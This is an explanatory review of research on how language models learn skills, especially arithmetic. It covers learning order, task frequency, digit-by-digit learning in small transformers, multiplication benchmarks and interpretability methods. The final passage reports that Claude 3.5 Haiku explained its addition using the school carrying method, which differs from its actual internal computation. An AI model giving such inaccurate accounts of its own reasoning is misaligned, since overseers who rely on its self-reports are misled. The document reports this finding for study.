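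By the end of training, Pythia 12B had reached 30% on only seven of the 44 skills. These included the sixth-grade skill, so the model acquired some ability with exponents while still failing most of the skills taught in the grades between. A pupil works out 4³ by multiplying 4 × 4 × 4, but a model might recall the answer, because there are few small squares and cubes and they appear often in text. The order in which a model learns skills can correlate with the curriculum even if the model skips many steps in this way, and Gagné expected some human learners to skip steps too.

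Finished models also don't seem to have all learned skills in the same order. If they had, the better of two models should be at least as good at every skill, but Mishra and colleagues found that this held for only 23% of pairs. With 44 skills to compare, a little noise is enough to break the pattern, but some differences were far too large to be noise. The small models Gemma 7B and phi-2 had nearly the same overall score (62% and 63%). On a fourth-grade test of arithmetic with multi-digit numbers, Gemma scored 94% and phi-2 only 22%. When asked to compare two fractions, phi-2 scored 90% and Gemma 19%. Gemma's 19% is worse than guessing among "greater", "less" and "equal", so it may have misunderstood what kind of answer to give.

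Rankings on single skills were just as uneven. Gemini 1.5 Pro was third overall but 19th at a kindergarten skill, finding the number that makes 10 when added to a given number. Llemma 34B, a model specialised in mathematics, was 13th overall but first at this skill. When most models score nearly perfectly, small differences in score can produce large gaps in rank, so these rankings don't show that Gemini lacked the skill.

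### How often a skill comes up

Adding small numbers and copying short strings are simple tasks, but they are probably also common in training text. Models could therefore learn skills in a regular order because some appear more often than others, even if no skill depended on another. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Why Larger Models Learn More* while trying to explain why small models fail to learn tasks that larger ones learn.

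They began with small artificial networks that had to learn 32 unrelated tasks at once. Each task consists of features, which are separate pieces of information that the network needs to predict the answer. A network of a given width has room for a limited number of features. Huang and colleagues proved that the best choice for such a network is to keep the features with the highest utility:

utility of a feature = frequency of its task × importance of the feature within the task

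Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the training examples and another makes up 5%. In each task, the first feature has an importance of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The features then rank as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
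| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network with room for four features learns the common task in detail and nothing about the rare one. This would be true even if the rare task were as simple as possible, with only one feature. The network could represent the rare task, but only by giving up something that reduces its overall error more. Huang and colleagues trained such networks up to ten times longer and saw no improvement.

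Small networks also struggle to retain what they learn about the rare task. When an example of it comes up, training adjusts the weights to fit it. If the network hasn't yet mastered the common tasks, training on them keeps making large changes to the same weights, which undo the adjustment before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop". A wide network masters the common tasks, so training on them changes its weights less, and it can keep what it learned from one rare example until the next.

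To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. Both tasks used 100 tokens picked at random. In one, the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to learn which of two tokens came first. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, with tokens standing for the numbers. The models trained on half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half, so they couldn't succeed just by memorising pairs.

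The invented tasks ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples in every batch of training text to one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones, and each model learned the more frequent tasks first. With the same total number of examples, models did worse when 100 examples arrived together in every hundredth batch than when one arrived in every batch. This is consistent with models forgetting between examples.

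None of the invented tasks contained or was part of another task, but they still had a regular place in the order. Frequency alone can therefore make one skill appear before another. This weakens any argument based on the orders that Liu and Mishra found, because neither order shows whether the skills depend on each other or only differ in how common or difficult they are.

On this account, a model could learn complex tasks before simple ones if the simple ones are rare enough in its training data. It might learn a lot of algebra, which is common in textbooks and on websites, before it learns to copy thousands of identical letters, which hardly anyone writes. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a case, and their largest model had only 4 billion weights. They report that larger models can retain much rarer tasks, so the skills a leading model lacks should be ones its training very rarely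 requires. They suggest that adding examples of a rare task to the training data may be cheaper than building a larger model.

### Prerequisites as savings in training data

A researcher can test whether one skill helps a model learn another by changing the training data, instead of only watching the order in which skills appear. *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses such a test to define a prerequisite. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. Since only half of the mixture is about B, A has to be quite useful for learning B to meet this condition.

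One of their tests used chains of variables, such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", and required the model to give the value of one variable. A model with 125 million weights learned to give the third variable's value in 35.9% fewer training steps when the questions were split equally among the first, second and third variables than when they were all about the third. Only a third of the questions in the mixed set were about the third variable, so the model needed about a fifth as many questions about it.

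But the model that trained only on questions about the third variable eventually reached the same low error. It may still have learned to work out the first two variables along the way, because the third depends on them. Separate practice on a prerequisite of this kind reduces the training a model needs, but the model can do without that practice if it gets enough examples of the harder skill.

Chen and colleagues trained a model on natural text to write questions in Spanish. For the same amount of training, its error was 4.1% lower when three quarters of its examples were about writing questions in English or answering questions in either language than when all of them were about writing questions in Spanish. They used relations like this between skills to choose training data for a model with 3 billion weights. That model did better after a billion tokens of further training on the chosen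 data than after 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from all sources.

The definition also allows two skills to be prerequisites of each other, which is impossible for lessons taught one after the other. When Chen and colleagues grouped a set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible links between groups met the definition. Almost every type helped with almost every other, so there was no useful order to follow. For legal texts grouped by source, only 3.9% of the possible links met it.

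The model also learned to give the ones digit of three-digit sums in 32% fewer steps when half of its examples asked for the tens digit instead. Written arithmetic would suggest the opposite order, because the tens digit of a sum may depend on a carry from the ones, while the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digits. Chen and colleagues connect this result with earlier evidence that models don't always learn the ones digit first.

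## Small models trained on arithmetic

Pretraining text involves so many skills at once that researchers can rarely tell why a language model learned one before another. They have more control when they train a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic alone. Because they choose every example, they know the model has not learned the answers elsewhere. They can score each digit of the answer separately throughout training to see when the model learns each sub-skill. They can also corrupt one part of the task and check whether the model still learns the rest, which they cannot find out by testing a finished model.

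Arithmetic suits these experiments because the school method breaks each problem into definite steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such steps as a graph, where each point is a partial result with arrows to the results that depend on it. For example, to multiply 7 by 49, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then calculates 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343.

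Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a network with 10.6 million weights to add two numbers of up to three digits. The network never became fully accurate when it wrote the answer in the usual order, but it did when it wrote the answer backwards, with the units digit first. They explain that the leading digit of the answer depends on every digit of both numbers, whereas the units digit depends on only two. The network needed even fewer training examples when the examples included written-out steps.

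However, the network had not learned a general method for addition. When Lee and colleagues left numbers of one length out of the training data, it had trouble adding numbers of that length. If the missing length is short, such a network may be able to add long numbers but not shorter ones.

### Addition from the highest digit down

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that networks learn addition from the highest column down to the units, although the success of backwards answers might suggest that they start with the units, as children do. The researchers trained a network of the same design and size on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They drew each number at random from 0 to 999 and gave every digit its own token.

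The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. It took about 25,000 training steps to learn the tens digit and about 40,000 to learn the units. The order was the same when the network had to write the answer backwards, with 1740 written as 0471. For a long stretch of that training, it got the units digit wrong at the start of its answers but still got the thousands digit right at the end.

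Writing the answer backwards also slowed this network down, although it had helped the one that Lee and colleagues trained. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used sums of two numbers and far fewer examples, and measured how much data the network needed. When Zhao and colleagues tried sums of two numbers, the network still learned the highest digit first, whether the answer was written forwards or backwards. Writing backwards can therefore make addition easier to learn without changing the order in which the network learns the digits.

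Changing the random starting weights, reversing the digits of the input or shuffling the digits of the answer also did not change the order in which the network learned the digits. With RoPE as its positional encoding, the network learned the upper three digits in the same order but had still not learned the units digit after more than 2 million steps. The only partial exception was a network with a different kind of attention, in which the units digit overtook the tens digit late in training.

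The network learned much faster when its training examples included written working. The standard network needed about 60,000 training steps. It needed about 10,000 when the examples also listed the digits in each column, and only 1,000 when they gave each column's total as well. Even then, the network learned the thousands digit first and the other three digits almost together.

### Why the units digit comes last

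The sum 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 shows why the thousands digit is easy to learn. The hundreds digits, 3, 1, 3 and 9, add up to 16. The last two digits of each number are worth at most 99, so together they add at most 396 and carry at most 3 into the hundreds column. That column therefore comes to between 16 and 19, and the thousands digit must be 1. A network can get this digit right without adding the tens or the units.

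This shortcut works for most sums of this kind. The table shows how often the hundreds digits alone give the correct thousands digit.

| Sum of the hundreds digits ends in | Carry that would raise the thousands digit | Chance of such a carry | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 4 or more | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 2 or 3 | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| 9 | 1, 2 or 3 | 95.6% | 95.6% |

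Each final digit is equally likely, so the best guess is right about 94% of the time overall. A network can reduce its error a little by using just one of the four hundreds digits, since a number that begins with 9 makes a larger sum more likely.

The units digit offers no such start. In the example, the units digits are 9, 2, 2 and 7, which add up to 20, so the answer ends in 0. Suppose a network uses the first three, which add up to 13, but not the fourth. The fourth could be any digit from 0 to 9, so the answer is equally likely to end in any of the ten. Even after learning most of the rule, the network therefore makes as many mistakes as one that guesses, and training has no small improvement to build on. Judging whether a string has an odd or even number of ones is hard to learn for the same reason.

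At first, the hundreds and tens digits of the answer are just as hard to learn. They become easier once the network can estimate the size of the sum. For example, suppose it has worked out that a column, including any carry from the right, adds up to less than 10. If one of the digits is 9, the others must be 0 and the answer digit must be 9. The network could not infer anything about the answer digit from the 9 alone.

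Zhao and colleagues expressed this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They proved that, for random numbers, a hundreds, tens or units digit in the input has zero mutual information with the answer digit in the same column, but positive mutual information once the carry out of that column is known. The answer's thousands digit has positive mutual information with the input's hundreds digits even when no carry is known.

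The network's predictions matched this account. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the predictions for each answer digit depended on the input digits. Each time this dependence rose to the level found in the data, errors on that digit fell sharply. They conclude that the network first learns whichever pattern is easiest to detect, and that learning it makes the next pattern detectable. They did not look inside the network, so they have no direct evidence that it represents the carries.

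The size of the errors also suggests that the network estimates the sum and gradually becomes more precise. Zhao and colleagues plotted the errors after 1,000 to 1,800 steps on a scale from −800 to 800. A scale from −100 to 100 was enough after 8,000 to 12,000 steps, and one from −20 to 20 was enough after 60,000 steps.

A pupil and a network may both start with the easiest digit, but it is a different digit for each. For a pupil who has been taught the rule, the units digit is easiest because it involves no carry from another column. The thousands digit is easiest for a network, which has to learn the rule from examples, because a rough estimate of the answer is usually enough to get that digit right.

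### Training without the thousands digit

If the higher digits make the lower ones learnable, a network should have trouble with the lower digits when it can't learn the higher ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing one digit of every answer in the training data with a random digit. These are the results when the network wrote its answers backwards:

| Random digit | What the network learned |
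|---|---|
| Thousands | None of the lower digits |
| Hundreds | Not the units, and the tens only partly (more than 20% wrong) |
| Tens | The units, hundreds and thousands |
| Units | The tens, hundreds and thousands |

When the training data had a random thousands digit but correct lower digits, the network still got the lower digits wrong about 90% of the time after hundreds of thousands of steps, which is no better than guessing. This happened even though the network had to write the three lower digits before the random one.

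Random digits might also have disrupted training in general, since they are unlearnable. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which all the digits were correct, but errors on the thousands digit did not affect training. The lower digits stayed near 90% wrong for all 800,000 steps because the network lacked practice in predicting the thousands digit.

That practice is an unusual kind of prerequisite, because under these conditions the network didn't learn the simpler task without it, even though working out the units digit doesn't require the thousands digit. Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that practice on the tens digit helps a model learn the units digit fits this pattern.

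The network can still learn some lower digits without help from the digit immediately above, but it may need much more training. It learned the units digit when the tens digit was random. When it wrote answers in the usual order, a random hundreds digit only delayed learning of the tens digit from about 25,000 steps to 125,000, and of the units digit from about 40,000 to 200,000.

Partway through ordinary training, the network gets the thousands digit right but usually gets the units digit wrong, although a pupil would work out the thousands digit last. This looks like an advanced skill without the simpler ones, but estimating the thousands digit is less advanced than calculating it. To exceed 94% accuracy on that digit, the network has to use the tens and sometimes the units in the input, but only to judge whether the sum passes a multiple of 1,000.

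The gap also closed as training went on. Networks that ended up solving more than 97% of ordinary four-number sums also solved 95.2% of sums with the largest possible carry in every column. These networks learned the digits in an unusual order, but they did eventually learn the lower ones.

### Multiplying by one digit, comparing and sorting

The same reasoning explains why one network learned the units digit early. Zhao and colleagues trained it to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and it learned the digits of the answer from both ends towards the middle. The units digit of a product depends only on the units digits of the two numbers being multiplied, and either one alone can narrow down the answer. For example, anything multiplied by 5 ends in 0 or 5, and anything multiplied by an even digit ends in an even digit. A network can therefore improve at predicting the units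 digit before it knows the whole multiplication table.

In other tasks, one skill interfered with another. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to say which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal, and tested it on pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. After about 200 steps, the network got worse at pairs whose thousands digits differed. It was apparently learning to answer "equal" when digits matched, and the other three digits in these pairs matched. It later learned to handle both cases. A model can fail at a simple task that it could do earlier in training, so a single checkpoint may give the wrong impression of what it has learned.

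A network trained to sort four numbers first learned to recognise their lengths and then to compare their digits, learning most digit positions in parallel. Early on, it often put 2774 before 524, presumably because 2 is less than 5. Later it sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the list. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, it might write 6582 and 6689 in the middle, as if it had sorted the last digits separately. It made this kind of error in 6.6% of cases where sorting by the second digit and sorting by the fourth gave opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% of cases where they gave the same order. A person might put the numbers in the wrong order but would be unlikely to swap their last digits.

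Zhao and colleagues found the clearest case of a missing simple skill when they changed the training data, drawing all four numbers at random from 0 to 9,999. The network soon sorted new lists of this kind perfectly, but it got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers all had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Most people would find such a list easier to sort than one of four-digit numbers, because they only have to compare the lengths.

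Such lists are rare in random data. Nine tenths of the numbers from 0 to 9,999 have four digits, and only one in a thousand has a single digit. The chance that four random numbers have four different lengths is 24 × 0.001 × 0.009 × 0.09 × 0.9, or about 1 in 57,000. The sorting data usually has 100,000 examples, which would include fewer than two such lists on average. The network's perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can sort by length.

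This supports Huang and colleagues' idea that a model can lack a simple skill because the skill is rarely useful in training. Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem in a small network by making three-digit and four-digit numbers equally common, and the network then learned early to compare the numbers' lengths.

### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

Some skills don't develop under ordinary training even when every example requires them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards so that the network produced the units digit of the answer first.

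When the examples contained only the question and the answer, the network got 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. If it had been 81% accurate on each of the eight digits independently, it would have got about 18.5% of the products right (0.81⁸). Its errors were concentrated in the middle of the answer, and nearly every product had at least one. Neither more training nor a 12-layer network helped.

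The middle digits depend on more intermediate results than the others. To find any digit of a product, one can add up the products of the digit pairs that belong in its column, together with the carry from the right:

running sum = products of digit pairs in the column + carry

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. These are the first four columns of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

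| Column | Products of digit pairs | Carry | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |

The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. As in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it began with digits that depend on little information or that a rough estimate can determine. But this network never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest one.

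Bai and colleagues successfully trained a network of the same size in two ways. In one, they put written working between each question and its answer, and removed eight more tokens of it after each pass through the data until none was left. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. In the other, they added a training signal that rewarded the network for tracking the running sum of each column, and never showed it written working. This network got 99% right. The two-layer design was therefore capable of multiplication, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights.

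Bai and colleagues then examined how multiplication worked inside the network trained with disappearing steps. In the first layer, attention picked out pairs of digits, one from each number, and stored the sum of their representations at a particular position in the text. This sum identifies the two digits but is not yet their product. To produce each answer digit, the second layer looked up the stored pairs that affect that digit. For the hundreds digit, for example, it looked up the three pairs in that column and others that contribute to the carry.

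Bai and colleagues could also estimate the running sum much more accurately from this network's internal activity than from that of the network with ordinary training. When they changed one digit of a question, the successful network's predictions changed for all the answer digits that depended on it, while the failed network's predictions changed for only some of them. These operations are prerequisites in the sense that a model uses them internally, and the network that lacked them could not do the whole task either. The evidence would be stronger if Bai and colleagues had disabled the stored pairs and shown that the successful network then failed.

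Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, meaning that the network has to combine information from distant parts of the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these distances come from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of all digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights can multiply. However, the grid already supplies the pairs that Bai's network had to learn to find. The result shows that the right layout makes multiplication much easier, but not that a network would discover that layout itself.

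A network can also learn the simpler skills and still fail at the task that combines them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with 10.6 million weights that multiplied numbers by splitting them by place value, writing 983 × 43 as (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It usually got products like 9 × 4 = 36 right, added the correct number of zeros, and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But it got none of the multi-digit multiplications right, mainly because it had to add as many as nine numbers in one step at the end.

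The study attributes this to the network having too few layers, six, for such a long sum. That is doubtful, because Bai's network combined 16 digit pairs with only two layers, although it could spread the work over eight answer digits. A simple test would be to let the six-layer network, which could already add two numbers, write a subtotal after each addition.

### Long multiplication in current models

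Large models have improved greatly at multiplication since the early experiments. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, who later worked on the study by Bai and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and that o1, an early reasoning model, struggled beyond nine digits. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about Bai's study, still says that even the best systems fail at four-digit multiplication, but this is no longer true of models that can write out their working.

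*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplications, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. The hardest problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The models apparently had no calculator, since one referred to a computational tool that didn't exist. Seven problems are too few to show how reliable these models are, and the hardest uses such familiar numbers that its answer may appear in training text. No model had solved it in May 2025, but a rounding error had made the expected answer slightly wrong, so a correct answer would have counted as a mistake.

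*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models got more than half of multiplications right up to eight digits, while smaller models failed from four digits and all the models failed at 15. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, and models with little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), models averaged 7,391 tokens per multiplication in base 7, out of a limit of 10,240. Base 7 uses the same method as ordinary multiplication, but models can rely less on memorised products.

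These models therefore have the simpler skills of long multiplication but need to write out the steps to combine them. GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82 is consistent with this, because Sato did not let it write out the steps.

Addition also becomes unreliable when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for GPT-5. The models either misaligned the numbers and added digits from different columns, or made a carrying error, such as carrying from a column that came to 9 or failing to carry from one that came to 10.

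Errors on the borderline carries seemed independent of one another, and each carry had about the same chance of going wrong. A model that writes the highest digit first has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't written yet, and a column that adds up to 9 or 10 is the hardest to judge from an estimate. The errors are therefore compatible with the kind of estimation that Zhao's networks learned, but Bie and colleagues didn't examine how the models reached their answers.

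### From small networks to large ones

Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks, with 20 million and 100 million weights, also learned addition from the highest digit down, though they needed more steps than the original network. Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with a billion weights, could not solve any of the four-number sums before they fine-tuned it. After 200,000 steps it was still not fully accurate, but it was learning the digits in the same order. Larger size and pretraining evidently did not make these models learn addition as a pupil would.

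Zhao and colleagues' test of finished language models is weaker evidence. They took 50 word problems that involve adding several numbers and made them longer with up to six extra clauses, such as another group of customers who each buy some DVDs. All ten open models they tested became less accurate as the problems grew. Some errors came from leaving out a number or counting it twice, which Zhao and colleagues compare to the mixed-up digits in sorting. But people also lose track of items in a long list, and such slips alone would make longer problems harder. The models had at most about 9 billion weights and are now well behind the leading ones. Zhao and colleagues say the results don't prove that large models work the same way as their small networks.

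*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small pretrained language models on 16,991 multiplications, to be answered without working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it estimated the product's size well even when it got some digits wrong. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bai's successful network also separated odd digits from even ones in its internal representation.

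However, the tens digits of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such pattern. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too inaccurate for it to appear, but differences in their training or design could also explain its absence. If language models of similar size differ this much, a small network trained only on arithmetic can't represent all of them.

Scale may also change what a model can learn. Bai and colleagues found that a somewhat larger network, with 12 layers, did no better, but they cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% on multiplication after fine-tuning. They present this as another failure because the model stopped improving at 95%, though their own networks reached only 1%. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that a much larger network could help.

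Large language models also train on different data. Zhao's explanation assumes random digits, so a network can predict the units digit of a sum no better than chance until it uses every digit in the units column. Ordinary text contains many small and round numbers, and sums such as 2 + 2 appear so often that a model can memorise them. A large language model may therefore learn the units digit of small sums early, even if it learns long sums from the highest digit down.

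Most importantly, pretraining text contains worked examples, and reasoning models write out their own steps. Large models are therefore more like the small networks that learned from written working than the ones trained only on questions and answers. The failures of small networks are better evidence of what a large model can do when it has to answer immediately than of what it can do with a long chain of thought.

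## What studies of model internals show

A model's score on a composite task doesn't show whether it worked out the parts along the way. For example, a model that correctly names the capital of Hamlet's country may first identify Denmark, or it may go straight from the question to Copenhagen. Identifying the country is a prerequisite, in the sense of an operation the model uses, only in the first case.

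### Ways of looking inside

A transformer's internal state is a long list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer updates. One way to read this state is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from it, such as how many r's the current word contains. If the probe does well on words it wasn't trained on, the state must contain information about the count. But the model may never use that information, and a powerful probe can compute something that the model hasn't.

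The logit lens shows which tokens a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It takes the model's last step, which turns the final layer's state into a probability for every token, and applies it to the earlier layer's state, so it needs no training. If "Denmark" ranks high in a middle layer and "Copenhagen" ranks highest in later layers, the model probably identified the country as a step toward its capital. The method misses any information that a middle layer stores in a different form from the final layer.

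Researchers test whether a model uses the information they find in it by interfering with the network. They may switch off some of its parts and see what the model can no longer do, or copy the internal state from one question into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose a researcher copies a state from a question about the flag of Macbeth's country into the question about the capital of Hamlet's, and the answer changes from "Copenhagen" to "Edinburgh". The copied state must have contained information about the country, because the question about the flag had nothing to do with capitals. Interference can also mislead, because switching off a part may have no effect if another part does the same job, or may damage the network in ways that have little to do with the task.

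### Answers with and without an intermediate result

Khandelwal and Pavlick, who measured the compositionality gap in test scores, also examined the internals of Llama 3 3B on composite questions that it answered correctly. The model reached only some of these answers through a detectable intermediate result. When it had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers first. For "bogus", the sequence would be "authentic" and then "auténtico". When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the year appeared without any sign of the director.

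Each intermediate result's score was the reciprocal of its best rank among all the tokens in the logit lens, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 1/10. In 82% of the examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model tended to represent the intermediate result clearly or hardly at all. Tasks of the same form could also differ. For example, adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling.

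Traces of an intermediate result were stronger in some tasks than in others, and the best predictor of this difference was how the model represents the inputs and answers. A model has one list of numbers for each token it reads and another for each token it can write. For some tasks, adding the same fixed list to the numbers for any input gives roughly the numbers for the right answer, so the model could get the answer in a single step. The traces were weaker in tasks where this shortcut fitted better. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the results for four other models were similar. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models compute in steps only when pretraining hasn't already given them a good way to get the answer directly.

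Accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result was present (r² = 0.22), so the direct route was not clearly worse. But all of these questions used familiar facts and words. A model that computes in steps should cope better with new combinations, but Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test this.

Researchers tested whether the model uses the intermediate results. They copied an internal state from a run where the model was asked for the German for a word's opposite into a run where it was asked for the Spanish for a different word's opposite. The output shifted towards the Spanish for the first word's opposite, which neither question had asked for, so the copied state must have carried the English opposite. The effect was smaller in tasks about products and companies.

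The evidence for the direct route is weaker, because failing to detect an intermediate result doesn't show that it is absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick could look only for the first token of each intermediate result, so they might have to recognise Martin Scorsese from "Martin" alone. A second method of reading the states gave similar findings but had the same limitation.

### Why a known fact may be unusable

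An intermediate result doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick often found the intermediate result even when the model got both steps right separately but the whole problem wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation based on small eight-layer transformers. The researchers trained them on invented facts, such as "A's r is B", and on two-step chains built from some of those facts, then tested them on new chains.

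| | Second fact had appeared in training chains | Second fact had appeared only alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First fact had appeared in training chains** | Perfect accuracy | Near chance |
| **First fact had appeared only alone** | Clear improvement, later in training | Near chance |

In all four cases, the models had learned every fact and formed the intermediate result by the fifth layer, but the failure occurred in the layers above. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a chain, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they had not learned to do that for facts that appeared only on their own in training.

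To test this explanation, the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the text through them twice. The second pass could then use the same lookup as the first, and the models succeeded on all four kinds of chain. A model can therefore answer a question about a simple fact correctly and still be unable to use that fact as a step in a chain, because the fact is stored too early in the network. A separate test of the fact cannot detect that the model lacks the skill of using it at that later point.

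Larger models may not work through chains so neatly. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes substantial evidence that models compute intermediate results layer by layer. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order breaks down in longer chains. They copied internal states from GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt that made the model write out what each state contained. In two-step questions, the intermediate result became readable before the final answer. In four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer first became readable at an average layer of 4.2, before the first intermediate result at 5.6.

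The researchers suggest that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them. Such a model could begin to favour an answer before working out the steps, and still use the intermediate results to confirm it. The readings from early layers are noisy, so the exact layer numbers are not very reliable, but the researchers filtered the readings in several ways and still found the reversal in four-step questions.

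### Addition by many narrow rules

Researchers can examine arithmetic more closely because they know exactly which steps the school method involves. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. They looked at individual neurons, units of the network that each output a single number, and found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama's performance.

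Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made those answers more probable. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even or when a number fell within a certain range. None of these rules can solve a problem alone, but a few together can. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule that favours answers below 165 then leaves only 158, the correct answer.

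Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general procedure nor simply memorise answers. They checked the rules by disabling neurons. When they disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. When they disabled 25 relevant neurons per layer in Pythia 6.9B, accuracy fell almost to zero.

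Llama had at least as many relevant rules for the problems it got wrong as for the ones it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. These errors therefore came from weak combined support rather than from one missing step. Pythia's checkpoints showed no sign that it had used another method first. Narrow rules already accounted for most of its success at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, and the model gradually added more rules.

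Llama 3 reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that the school method needs. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently, which is one reason not to generalise too far from Llama 3.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for following a calculation through a model. They trained a more readable substitute to imitate parts of the network, then traced which of its components contributed to a particular answer. When they applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that the model adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, the paths work like this:

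1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrives at about 92.
2. Another path finds the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the answer ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95. Since 85 is 7 away and 95 is only 3 away, the answer is 95.

Students are taught to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Claude uses one part of this method, the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. It apparently doesn't need a separate carrying step, because its estimate of the sum already determines the tens digit.

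When researchers at Anthropic asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's actual method to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever weight adjustments produced correct answers. A model's account of its own steps is therefore poor evidence of which simpler skills it used.

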